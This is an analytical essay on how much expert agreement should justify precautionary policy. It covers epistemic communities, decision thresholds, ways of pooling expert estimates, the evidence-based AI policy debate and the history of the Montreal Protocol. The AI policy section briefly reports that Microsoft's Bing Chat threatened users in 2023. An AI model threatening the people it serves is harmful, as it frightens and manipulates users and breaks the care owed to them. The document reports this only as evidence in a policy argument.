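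Dunlop's approach is more realistic but harder to refute, because learning can take years to show up in policy, if it ever does. The literature is also less substantial than its size suggests. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's 1992 introduction, but few used his four criteria to establish that an epistemic community existed. More often, scholars applied the term to any group of experts who gave advice.

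### Communities that failed

Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, studies experts who met Haas's definition of an epistemic community but did not always get what they wanted. They supported health technology assessment, in which specialists weigh the benefits and costs of drugs and other treatments to help decide what public funds should cover. Löblová expects such a community to spread its arguments, gain access to decision makers and then convince them.

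This worked in Poland. The experts trained officials, and some gained influence in the health ministry. They persuaded the minister that assessment would help with two urgent problems, complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. Poland set up an agency in 2005. The Czech Republic also had an active community and debated creating an agency between 2011 and 2013, but did not do so.

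In *Halted Diffusion*, Löblová (2016) concludes from documents and 77 interviews that Czech policymakers did not want the experts' input. She argues that complexity and uncertainty are not enough to make officials listen. Officials must also want expertise, which they may do because they face a pressing problem or want a decision to look legitimate. She also finds that the interests of other groups, such as industry and insurers, were close to irrelevant while policymakers saw no need for expertise.

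Demand is a useful addition if researchers can observe it before the decision. In Poland they could, because the ministry's problems existed whether or not it created an agency. Otherwise, when officials ignore advice, it is too easy to infer that they had no demand for it. A similar problem affects the theory as a whole. Cross's summary of earlier research lists 12 conditions that make expert communities more persuasive, so a scholar can nearly always explain a failure by finding one that was missing. Löblová offers several explanations for the long delay in establishing health technology assessment at the European level, including opposition from member states and a lack of cohesion, and leaves the choice between them to further research.

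The larger problem is that scholars have mostly studied successes. Imagine 60 policy disputes. In 40 of them a united group of experts recommends a policy, and the government adopts it in ten. In the other 20 there is no such group, and the government adopts a similar policy in five. The adoption rate is one in four in both cases, so the experts made no difference. But a scholar who studies only the ten successes with experts will find each time that the experts briefed ministers and the ministers followed their advice. Interviews and documents would not correct the impression that the experts mattered, because they would accurately show that the briefings took place and that ministers did what the experts advised.

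Haas's Mediterranean work is less vulnerable to this problem than most because it included countries where the experts had little access. Many other studies cover a single case in which experts were active and policy changed. Rowlands had to make a prediction for every country on his list, including those that did nothing, so his 13 wrong predictions are easy to count. His results look worse than those of the case studies of expert influence partly because he tested his theory on more cases where it could fail.

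## How much agreement a precautionary decision requires

Studies of expert influence try to explain when governments act, but they leave open how much agreement a government should require first. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who "wait for very high strengths of evidence" before accepting that something causes harm, while opponents of precaution want policy to rest on evidence that strong. The right amount of agreement depends on what the precaution costs and what it might prevent, and a short calculation shows how.

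### A threshold for action

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cost L if it happened. A precaution costs C and removes a share e of the risk, so it lowers the probability from p to (1 − e)p. A government that does nothing can expect to lose pL. A government that acts pays C and can still expect to lose (1 − e)pL. Acting is therefore better when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL, or p > C/(eL).

Forecasters have long used a version of this rule that assumes the precaution works perfectly (e = 1). Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply it to a system that can send a doubtful answer to a human reviewer. If the answer has a 30 percent chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20 percent of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40 percent.

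Now let C = 1, L = 100 and e = 0.5. The threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. A government that waited until experts thought the harm more likely than not would be requiring a probability more than 25 times the threshold.

Under this formula, the government needs to know which experts are right about the risk only when the threshold falls between their estimates. If those estimates run from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, a measure that cost 0.04 would have a threshold of 0.08 percent, and every estimate would support it. A measure that cost 6 would have a threshold of 12 percent, and no estimate would support it. Disagreement about the remedy can matter just as much, because a measure that removes 5 percent of the risk instead of 50 percent has a threshold of 20 percent instead of 2 percent.

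Under this rule, if L is the death of everyone, the threshold for almost any measure becomes tiny, and a probability that somebody made up could justify enormous expense. This is a good reason to ask where p came from, but not to insist that p be high.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose five experts put the probability of harm at 0.1 percent and five put it at 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent, which is above the 2 percent threshold, so the government should act.

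Many forecasters would instead combine the estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptics' odds are 1 to 999 and the worried experts' odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying 999 by 9 and taking the square root gives about 95, so the pooled odds are 1 to 95, or roughly 1 percent. At that probability the government should not act, even though the experts' estimates are the same as before.

The rule for combining estimates also changes how many experts have to be worried. If ten experts each say either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the arithmetic mean passes 2 percent once two of them say 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds requires seven.

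Which rule is correct depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on a discussion forum, applies this to the case where one expert has taken everything into account and the others add nothing, but you can't tell which expert that is. The geometric mean is exactly right when two experts have separate evidence and both overstate it by the same amount. For instance, each might report odds of 16 to 1 on evidence that justifies only 4 to 1.

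When experts have independent evidence and report it accurately, neither mean is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who first think a claim is 10 percent likely, collect evidence separately, and each arrive at 25 percent. Both means are then 25 percent, but someone with both sets of evidence should think the claim is 50 percent likely.

The main complaint about averaging is that very low estimates barely affect the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes this point in favour of the geometric approach, which gives weight to experts who say that something is very unlikely. A reader of the forum essay offered a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people say that the chance of winning is one in a hundred million, and the tenth says it is one in ten. The average is about 1 percent, which would make a cheap ticket a very good bet. Another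 reader replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Nine people guess that they are very unlikely to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are the same in both cases, so you cannot use them to decide whom to believe.

Averaging seems the better default when experts disagree about whether a mechanism of harm exists at all, since only one side's model is then roughly right. But it gives a lone alarmist a lot of power. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and one says 20 percent, the average is just over 2 percent. The geometric mean gives similar power to a lone sceptic. If nine experts say 10 percent and one says one in a trillion, the pooled estimate falls below 1 percent. Users of forecasting sites report that pooling odds has beaten averaging on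 questions with known answers. That is useful evidence about elections and wars, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about unprecedented catastrophes.

The number of experts can also be misleading. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with correlated errors is only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources. In the simplest case, n equally accurate experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

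Agreement within an epistemic community may not be strong evidence, because its members by definition share causal beliefs and tests of validity, and often use the same data and models. They may have good reasons for what they share, but a government that hears the same conclusion from 50 of them has not received 50 independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to 50 sceptics who trained in the same departments or work for the same firms.

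### Waiting to learn

The threshold applies when the government must decide now. Suppose instead that a year of research will show which group of five experts is right, and that the two groups are equally likely to be right. With the same costs as before, a government that acts now can expect to lose 3.53: 1 for the measure and 2.53 from the harm that remains. A government that waits will adopt the measure only if the worried experts are right. It can expect to lose 3.05, so the information is worth about 0.48.

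That result assumes that the harm does not arrive during the year and that the measure would work as well after the year as it would now. If the delayed measure would remove only 30 percent of the risk, the expected loss from waiting rises to 4.05, and the government should act at once. The break-even point is about 40 percent. Waiting is sensible if the delay barely reduces the measure's effectiveness and the research is likely to settle the question.

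Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered the development of a natural area that nobody could later restore. A government that preserves the area can still develop it next year if it learns that preservation was not worthwhile, but it cannot undo development. They concluded that the expected benefits of development should be reduced to account for this loss of choice. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and showed that planners who ignore the chance to learn will choose the irreversible option too often.

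The chance of learning does not always favour precaution, because precautions can be irreversible too. A government cannot easily recover the money it spent on replacing an industry's equipment, or reassemble a workforce after a ban. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a model in which consumption today adds to a danger in the future. They found that the prospect of better science could justify either more or less caution now, depending on people's attitudes to risk. It justifies more only if people's prudence (roughly, how much more they save when the future becomes riskier) exceeds twice their aversion to risk, and many plausible preferences do not meet that condition.

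Governments may also misjudge how much there is to learn. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that people tend to be overconfident and to neglect possible surprises, which can lead them to underestimate the value of information. For example, a panel that is too sure of its estimate will see little reason to fund research that might overturn it.

### Deciding without probabilities

All this presumes that experts can give probabilities worth using. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, considered what to do when they can't. He defended a rule called maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he limited it to cases that meet three conditions:

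1. Decision makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

Under this rule, disagreement among experts about probability can support precaution, because it is a sign that reliable probabilities are missing. But some agreement is still necessary, because if half the experts think the proposed mechanism of harm is impossible, it isn't clear that the threat is realistic.

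The second condition is demanding because the precaution has to guarantee a tolerable result. In the running example, the measure halves the probability of a loss of 100. If the harm happens anyway, the total loss is 101, including 1 for the measure, while the worst loss from doing nothing is 100. Read literally, maximin therefore favors doing nothing. If the measure halved the damage instead of its probability, the worst loss would be 51 with the measure and 100 without it, and maximin would favor acting.

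*There is no core to precaution* objects to Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) is more favorable to worst-case reasoning but bases it on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. If that is right, a government could give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when experts agreed on the probabilities.

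Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) does not commit to maximin. In his account, versions of the precautionary principle differ in the level of harm and the level of evidence they require, and in the precaution they recommend. For example, a government might restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Steel also requires the response to be proportional. This means that the version of the principle that supports a measure must not also count against it, and that among the measures that pass this test, governments should prefer those with lower costs and fewer side effects.

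Steel uses the first requirement to answer Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids both action and inaction. The objection holds if any risk is enough to trigger the principle. With a higher threshold, the harm iron acetate does to animals would not rule out treating the dying lake. Sunstein himself moved partly in this direction in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he accepted a narrower principle against catastrophic risks.

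The reply is weaker when both sides can point to a plausible disaster. Critics of the halt in American nuclear construction after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident argue that it left the country dependent on fossil fuels, and that people now invoke precaution against fossil fuels too. A government that faces large dangers either way has to compare their size and likelihood, so it cannot avoid arguing about probabilities.

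### How often precaution turns out to be unnecessary

If governments often acted against harmless things, that would be a practical reason to demand more agreement. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent on a scale used by climate scientists) that the risk did not exist.

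Only four cases qualified. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and in 1977 it required warning labels on the artificial sweetener saccharin. American regulators were also slow to allow the irradiation of food.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for instance, damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including mobile phones, Hansen and Tickner judged the evidence still unsettled. The rest were alarms that led to no regulation (such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism), disputes that considered only part of a risk, and trade-offs between risks.

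Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their review shows that critics' lists of overreactions are unreliable, but finding four false positives among 88 alleged cases doesn't establish how often precaution goes wrong. That would require a sample of precautionary decisions, and the 88 cases are critics' complaints, most of them from a few books. Many of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false positives. The review doesn't count regulation of a real but trivial risk as a false positive, however much it costs, although many critics have this kind of regulation in mind. The claim that false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings is also weak, because the editors of the series mostly chose cases of ignored warnings.

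The swine flu case is the most instructive, because the experts largely agreed. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919. New strains had tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next, and every new strain had caused a major epidemic. Most members of the government's advisory committee wanted to vaccinate everyone as soon as possible. Before President Ford decided, his budget office asked how probable an epidemic was, how serious it would be and whether scientists fully agreed. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

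Agreement did not prevent the mistake, but Ford's decision was not obviously unreasonable. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the cost of an epidemic like that of 1968, the threshold probability was about 7 percent, before counting the vaccine's side effects. Many people who had seen the evidence from Fort Dix would have put the probability higher. A better criticism is that the committee never openly discussed one member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others had privately dismissed the suggestion because distribution would take too long. Storing the vaccine would have preserved the option to vaccinate at the risk of starting late, which is the trade-off in the waiting example.

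### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same argument is now taking place about AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him saying there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. That year *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. It called for taxonomies of risks and possible policies, research on how much AI adds to existing dangers, and a plan for which policies would suit which conditions.

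Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that these goals were too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. They also argued that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. A record of safe operation can also be falsely reassuring, as it was for the space shuttle programme before the loss of Challenger.

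Their most pointed criticism concerns industry's role. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence can serve the same purpose in AI. They report that the 2024 article omitted commercial affiliations for five of its 17 authors, including a senior post at Meta. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, but did not name them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American regulators, describes a related danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

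These are good reasons to check who produced the evidence, but they do not show that the evidence for a given AI risk is strong. Tobacco companies demanded more research when a lot of evidence already pointed to harm. Someone with bad motives can make the same demand and still be right that little is known.

Another argument for waiting is that estimates of the probability of catastrophic AI risk are meaningless because there is no past data with which to calibrate them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view of the estimates in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and they also argue against the precautionary principle. If they are right, the threshold formula is of little use here. But a lack of meaningful probabilities is also Gardiner's first condition for maximin, so it does not by itself favour waiting. A better objection to using maximin for AI is that many people care a great deal about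 the technology's potential benefits, so his second condition may not be met.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a nutrition label requirement. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 goals include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

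The waiting example supports Casper and colleagues up to a point. In that example, information showing which experts were right was worth 0.48, nearly half the cost of the precaution. A reporting rule that produced this information for less than that would be worth having, even if it removed none of the risk and the experts agreed about nothing. But the reports would have to settle the dispute, and much of the disagreement concerns models that do not exist yet, whereas an incident report can show what a current model did. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" without estimating it, and 15 such rules could cost a small developer much more than one.

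The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article reserved its high standard for highly committal policy. It also called for incident reporting and a registry, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Bommasani and colleagues returned to the subject in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), arguing that policy should both follow evidence and speed up its production. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group that advised Newsom after his veto, also recommended that developers disclose more.

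People still disagree about how much evidence should justify rules that stop a company from building or releasing something. Critics of process rules fear that these rules will lead to such restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that restrictions were necessary. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts policymakers to read the evidence well, but many opponents of AI regulation lack that trust.

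## What scientists agreed on when governments acted on ozone

Accounts of the ozone treaties often say that the science came first and policy followed. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), credits policymakers with having "listened to science". But *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, Morris's paper for the same institute, says that governments began the phase-out "long before the science was certain". Both can be right if scientists were sure of some things and unsure of others. Checking this requires comparing each decision with what scientists knew at the time.

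### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. The atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

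Other gases interrupt the cycle. Chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither product destroys ozone, so their chlorine is harmless until another reaction releases it. The total loss of ozone therefore depends on dozens of reaction rates, which chemists had to measure in the laboratory. A single new measurement could change the forecast a great deal without casting doubt on the basic cycle.

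When Molina and Rowland proposed this mechanism in June 1974, they estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if emissions stayed constant, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. Any damage would also keep growing for a while after scientists detected it, so a government that waited to see ozone loss would commit itself to more of it. This was a reason to act early that did not depend on observations of the ozone layer.

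### The aerosol ban

In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs as propellants in spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, replied in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975 that it would stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that DuPont described the science in the same advertisement as a series of unsettled claims and counterclaims.

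American agencies announced a ban on most CFC aerosols in 1976 and issued the final rules in 1978. As Grundmann says, regulators had only a hypothesis and model calculations, and no data showing that the ozone layer had changed. Congress wrote this approach into the Clean Air Act in 1977, when it made a "reasonable expectation" of harm enough to justify controls. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* wrongly puts the ban after the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which makes it look like a response to observed damage.

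The ban also cost little, because pumps and roll-ons could replace deodorant sprays. Morris quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, who saw "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Benedick, who later led the American delegation in the ozone negotiations, recalled in a 2001 address that so many consumers had stopped buying CFC sprays that the domestic market collapsed before any regulation took effect.

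The government had an assessment from the National Academy of Sciences. NASA produced another in 1977, but it used the Academy's report as its starting point, according to *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere* (Hudson, 1977). The two reports were therefore far from independent.

### Estimates that rose, fell and rose again

The Academy revised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss three times in eight years. The table shows its estimates and one from an international assessment alongside what governments did.

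| Assessment | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, 1976 | 7.5% | The United States bans most CFC aerosols |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% | The United States adopts no further controls; the European Community caps production capacity and reduces aerosol use |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% | Governments negotiate a framework convention |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% | Governments sign the Vienna Convention (March 1985), without controls |
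| WMO and NASA, 1986 | 5–9% | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol (September 1987) |

The size of the estimate clearly did not determine policy. The United States acted on 7.5 percent and then did nothing more when the figure doubled. Other governments had reason to doubt the higher figure. Jacobs (1980) reports in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that, according to a British government study, scientists understood too little for such estimates to mean much. In November 1979, a UNEP committee met in Paris to consider new reports from both countries.

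The differences mattered for public health. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported an Academy estimate that every 1 percent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. At that rate, a 2 percent loss would mean 24,000 to 60,000 cases, and a 16.5 percent loss would mean roughly 200,000 to 500,000.

The Vienna Convention committed its members to research and the exchange of information. Negotiators also tried to agree on controls but failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on aerosols, which they had already largely adopted. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had. Each side was asking the other to bear the cost, and neither was under much pressure to compromise because the predicted ozone loss was only 2 to 4 percent.

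The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and several other bodies organised the 1986 assessment, the first in which all the main governments took part. Its chapter on forecasts, *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, treats the breakdown of CFCs and the chlorine cycle as "established". It also says it is "perhaps surprising" that forecasts had varied so much, given the simple outline of the problem.

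Six groups, one of them at DuPont, calculated what would happen if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level. All of them found an eventual ozone loss of about 5 to 9 percent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers had asked every group to use the same recommended reaction rates, and an error in one of those rates would make all six models wrong.

The groups agreed much less when their models also included changes in other gases. Methane ties up chlorine, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. In one set of runs, the modellers raised chlorine to about six times its natural background, doubled methane and carbon dioxide, and increased nitrous oxide by a fifth. The results ranged from a 5.2 percent loss of total ozone to a 0.2 percent gain. So in 1986 one modeller could truthfully have told a minister that CFCs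 would thin the ozone layer, and another that total ozone might not change once the other gases were included.

The models consistently predicted that more than half the ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres would disappear if emissions stayed constant. The effect on total ozone was much smaller and harder to estimate because most ozone lies at lower altitudes.

### A hole that no model predicted

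In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that about 40 percent of the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring. The highest forecasts had been for about half that loss, and only after many decades.

The explanation turned out to be chemistry that the models had left out. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds isolate the air over the pole, and the stratosphere gets so cold (below about −78°C) that thin clouds form there. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other:

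HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes, and when the sun returns in spring, even weak light splits it into chlorine atoms. The nitric acid stays in the particles, so its nitrogen is not available to bind the chlorine again.

The ordinary cycle would still be slow there, because the lower polar stratosphere has few free oxygen atoms for the second step. In a different cycle that doesn't need them, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine to form Cl₂O₂, which sunlight breaks apart into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule. The chlorine can then destroy nearly all the ozone in a layer several kilometres thick within weeks.

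Models before 1985 missed this because they included only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions of chlorine on particles, but nobody had shown that these reactions mattered. Most of the models also averaged the whole world into a single column of air, so they could not represent a cold pole. The modellers agreed partly because their models left out the same reactions. In this case the omission made the forecasts too mild, but nobody could have known from the agreement alone which way the error went.

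For two years scientists had three main explanations for the hole. Some blamed chlorine, and the theory that cloud particles helped it destroy ozone appeared in 1986. Others thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, which would mean the ozone had been moved rather than destroyed. A third group pointed to the peak in solar activity around 1980, which could have produced nitrogen compounds that attack ozone. If either the wind or the solar explanation was right, controls on CFCs would do nothing about the Antarctic hole.

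The solar theory required the air inside the hole to contain a lot of nitrogen oxides, the wind theory required it to be rising, and the chlorine theory required it to contain a lot of chlorine monoxide. Eighteen scientists took measurements at McMurdo Station in Antarctica between August and November 1986. Their results counted against the solar theory, but they were cautious about chlorine. Morris quotes Susan Solomon's summary for the group, that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role".

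### What was agreed in September 1987

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Members had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent below it from mid-1998. They also had to freeze consumption of three halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years. Members agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, the kind of incentive that Barrett thinks makes treaties work.

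When governments acted, scientists agreed on most of the mechanism. CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere, they released chlorine in the stratosphere, and chlorine destroyed ozone. Nearly everyone also accepted that rapid growth in emissions would eventually cause substantial ozone loss.

Scientists did not agree on how large the ozone loss would be, because that depended on reaction rates, other gases and how fast CFC sales would grow. They also had not agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Benedick calls the science of 1986 and 1987 "speculative" and says that measurements at the time showed neither the predicted ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, nor any of the predicted harm to health.

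No scientific model implied that 50 percent was the right reduction either. The United States had opened by asking for an eventual cut of up to 95 percent, while the European Community preferred a cap. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, said that a reduction of 10 to 20 percent was the most that was feasible within a decade. But modellers could compare remedies without knowing the size of the problem. Those whom UNEP brought together that April to examine different control plans could agree that a plan that allowed more chlorine would save less ozone, even if they disagreed about how much each plan would save.

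The negotiators formally kept the ozone hole off their agenda because an unexplained phenomenon was a poor basis for a treaty, but it's hard to believe they didn't think about it. Grundmann thinks it influenced the talks, and it had shown that ozone loss could be much worse than models had predicted.

### The evidence after the signature

While diplomats prepared to meet in Montreal, NASA was flying a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole. On a flight the day governments signed the Protocol, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the hole, and ozone fell almost in mirror image. Duke University's timeline of the case calls the flights the "smoking gun". In October, Michael McElroy of Harvard told a Senate hearing that there was no longer reason to doubt that chlorine from industrial gases was largely responsible for the hole.

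In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, confirmed this. It also reanalysed old ground measurements and found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by about 2 to 3 percent since 1969. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions in CFCs. Within ten days of the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making them.

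The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then called for a total ban that September, and the European Community agreed to one in March 1989. In London in June 1990, the members of the Protocol replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for it. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) treats the changes in the science after 1987 as a separate stage, which seems right because governments agreed to halve CFCs while scientists still disputed the cause of the hole and agreed to eliminate them after that dispute was settled.

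The Protocol made this possible because it required members to review the controls at least every four years in light of new assessments. The first Scientific Assessment Panel reported in 1989. Its chapter on the effects of possible substitutes drew heavily on a study by more than 50 scientists that 15 CFC producers had sponsored, so by then the industry was helping to supply the evidence used to regulate it. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. Benedick describes the treaty as a process for narrowing uncertainty, and its members could accept a modest first step partly because they knew they would review it. Those who thought the controls too strict could hope that the next assessment would support their view.

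### Who persuaded the governments

Haas attributes government action on ozone to an epistemic community. UCLouvain's chart of this community includes people in nearly every institution that mattered. Mostafa Tolba ran UNEP, Lee Thomas ran the EPA, and Robert Watson worked at NASA and organised the 1986 assessment. Other scientists on the chart include McElroy, Ralph Cicerone and Paul Crutzen. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, members persuaded individual officials and in some cases took over the channels through which governments made decisions. Their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation for every other government and producer.

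That last claim could be true even if other governments didn't believe the scientists. A European company that expected to lose the American market had a reason to look for substitutes, whatever it thought about chlorine's effect on ozone. Haas's evidence includes more than 35 interviews, but he conducted them between 1988 and 1990, after events had proved the community right. What people learned by 1988 may have led them to remember being more confident in 1986 than they were.

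Britain's case helps Haas's argument. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government opposed strong controls and in 1985 stopped funding their work. Benedick says that American chemical manufacturers took over the funding because they wanted the question settled either way. If published findings were enough to make a government act, Britain should have acted first. But Britain also had a large CFC producer, so its resistance fits the argument from interests just as well.

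Grundmann (2002) raises a more basic objection in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*. He argues that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community existed before the joint assessments. In the early 1980s there were six separate reports on the ozone layer, and Watson told him that industry and others concentrated on the differences between them. Watson set out to replace them with a single report. Before that, a few scientists campaigned for controls, and many of their colleagues considered Rowland an extremist.

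This is persuasive for the aerosol ban, when scientists lacked the common policy aim that Haas's definition requires, but less so for 1987, because by then the joint assessment existed and several members of the network were negotiating the treaty. Grundmann's own explanation, that campaigning scientists and the press created public pressure, has little evidence behind it. He counts eight articles in the *New York Times* in the weeks before the Protocol and two reports in the German press. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–1988 in which ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, so the press may have worried officials more than it worried the public.

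Litfin's evidence in *Ozone Discourses* is that analysts, especially at the EPA, talked about the level of chlorine in the atmosphere instead of the forecast loss of ozone. A rough calculation shows why this mattered. The 1986 assessment put 1980 emissions of CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, at 433,000 tonnes, and its concentration at 285 parts per trillion, which comes to about 6 million tonnes in the whole atmosphere. If the gas lasts about 100 years, sunlight removes roughly 60,000 tonnes a year. Emissions would have to fall by about 86 percent just to stop the concentration from rising.

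An official who heard that ozone might decline by 5 to 9 percent over a very long time might have thought a freeze was enough. The same official might have wanted a reduction of 85 percent or more after hearing that chlorine would keep rising for decades under a freeze, even though the chemistry was the same. The chlorine figure was also harder to dispute, because it depended only on emissions and atmospheric lifetimes, not on dozens of uncertain reaction rates.

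This is good evidence that framing affected the debate, as Litfin's general theory predicts. It is weaker evidence against Haas, because the community he describes included EPA officials, and the framing may have been one of the ways its members persuaded people. The chlorine frame also did not win outright at Montreal. With emissions at half their 1980 level, the concentration of CFC-12 would eventually have reached about three and a half times its 1980 level. India Environment Portal's review of the book adds that environmental groups became more influential after Montreal, once they learned to define the issue in terms of scientific assessments.

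### Substitutes

Industry's position changed before the science was settled. DuPont identified a replacement for one of its main refrigerants in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It cut back this research when regulation began to look unlikely, then in 1986 resumed it and said it would no longer oppose international controls. Dialogue Earth concludes that technology made political action possible. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also objects to accounts in which regulation drives innovation and companies merely adapt, because companies had much of the power over which technologies would be available.

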